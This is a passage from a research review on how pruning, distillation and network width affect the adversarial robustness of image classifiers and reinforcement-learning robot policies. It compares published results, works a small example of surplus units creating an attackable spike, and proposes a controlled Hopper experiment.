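Researchers have studied pruning and attacks far more in image classification than in reinforcement learning. In image classification, adversarial training usually works better with larger networks. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training and leaves fewer weights close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, networks pruned with their method had 47.1% accuracy under attack with 90% of their weights removed and 42.1% with 99% removed.

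*Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 methods that try to preserve robustness during pruning, and retests those with usable code against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The table gives accuracy under attack for three methods, before and after pruning the network ResNet18. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unpruned | 90% sparse | 99% sparse | SVHN, unpruned | 90% sparse | 99% sparse |
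|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 42.1 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 38.8 | 44.7 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 29.6 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered attacked accuracy in nine of ten comparisons on CIFAR-10 and in four of eight on SVHN. These comparisons cover two network designs and all the methods with an unpruned counterpart. HARP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.3% to 83.4% while its attacked accuracy fell by four points. The methods also retrain the network after pruning, which may explain some of the gains on SVHN.

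Piras and colleagues found that weaker tests had often made pruned networks look more robust than they were. One 90%-sparse network's published accuracy was 49.3% under a single gradient attack, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 42.9%. That difference is larger than HARP's entire drop from pruning on CIFAR-10.

They also found that when they pruned the smallest weights, choosing a suitable sparsity for each layer instead of using one for all of them raised ResNet18's attacked accuracy from 30.0% to 37.0% at 99% sparsity. An effect this large supports the suspicion that random pruning did well on the robots partly because of how it distributed weights between layers.

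Other studies report gains in robustness from pruning. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed 80% of the weights from classifiers to help them recognise unfamiliar styles of image. The pruned networks also resisted attacks better than unpruned ones at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2023) found that pruning generally increased the robustness that researchers could prove. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), covers both gains and losses in robustness, including a loss that one study attributed to reduced capacity.

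### Useful capacity and surplus weights

Large networks can be better at learning a robust policy and also contain weights that make it easier to attack. A small example shows how. A sensor reads 0 in one state and 1 in another, the right actions are −1 and +1, and an attacker can shift the reading x by 0.3. The straight line 2x − 1 gives the right action for every accurate reading, but an attack moves the action by 0.6. A network with two hidden units can avoid this:

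action = −1 + 5 × ReLU(x − 0.3) − 5 × ReLU(x − 0.7)

The action stays at −1 for readings up to 0.3 and at +1 from 0.7 upwards, so the attacker can't change it. The extra units let the policy stay flat around each true reading and change quickly in between. This policy's steepest slope is 5, compared with 2 for the line, so the more robust policy has the larger Lipschitz constant.

Now suppose training leaves three more units in the network, which add

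200 × ReLU(x − 0.19) − 400 × ReLU(x − 0.2) + 200 × ReLU(x − 0.21)

The three surplus units add a narrow spike of height 2 to the policy's output at a reading of 0.2. Accurate readings never fall there, so clean return doesn't change. But an attacker who shifts the reading from 0 to 0.2 can now turn the action from −1 to +1. Removing the three surplus units makes the policy robust again. Removing the first useful unit makes the action wrong in the second state even without an attack.

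Pruning therefore helps only if it removes the right weights, and magnitude does not reliably identify them. In this network, removing the smallest output weights first would delete the useful units, which have weights of 5, before the harmful ones, which have weights of 200 and 400.

This account may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Training without attacks does not penalise such spikes, so pruning may help a network trained this way a lot. Adversarial training removes many of the spikes and uses more of the network's capacity, so pruning can remove fewer spikes and do more damage. Hopper has only 11 observation variables, so a 256-unit policy probably has spare capacity even with SA regularisation. None of the robot experiments measured whether pruning removed surplus sensitivity, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

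### Separating sparsity from size

No published study appears to test reinforcement learning policies of different widths against SA-RL or PA-AD. There also seem to be no such tests of policies compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, or by distillation, which trains one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher.

Some related work uses the terms "quantisation" and "distillation" for methods that don't compress the network. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) quantises the observations, not the weights. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses distillation as part of a robust training method, but the student has the same architecture as the teacher.

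*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that distilled student networks kept most of their score under gradient attacks that reduced their teachers' scores to the minimum on Pong and almost to zero on RoadRunner. The students' clean scores were about the same as their teachers' on Freeway, BankHeist and Pong. However, the distillation method was designed to make the students robust, so their robustness isn't evidence that smaller networks resist attacks better.

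An experiment could separate the effects by training four kinds of Hopper policy:

| Policy | Units per hidden layer | Sparsity | Active weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, dense | 256 | 0% | 69,120 |
| Wide, pruned | 256 | 90% | 6,912 |
| Narrow, dense | 76 | 0% | 6,840 |
| Wide, dense, with shrunken weights | 256 | 0% | 69,120 |

The wide pruned and narrow dense policies have almost the same number of active weights, so a difference between them would come from sparsity. The two dense policies without a weight penalty differ only in width. The policy in the last row would have a penalty on large weights that brings each layer's Frobenius norm down to that of the pruned policy. If it were as robust as the pruned policy, the benefit would come from smaller weights, and pruning would be unnecessary. Barbara and colleagues have already made unpruned agents more robust by limiting the sensitivity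 of their networks.

Every agent should have a dense critic of the same size, so that pruning affects only the policy. The experimenters should fix the sparsity in advance. They should also tune the RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks separately for each agent, because settings that work well against one agent often fail against another.

Five training runs per policy would probably be too few. If the standard deviation between runs is 22% of the average return, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 14%, which could hide most of the gains that Pedley and colleagues reported. Twenty runs per policy would reduce it to 7%. Training the policies should be feasible, since all of their agents together took at most 109 hours on a graphics processor. Training strong attackers against each policy would take most of the compute.
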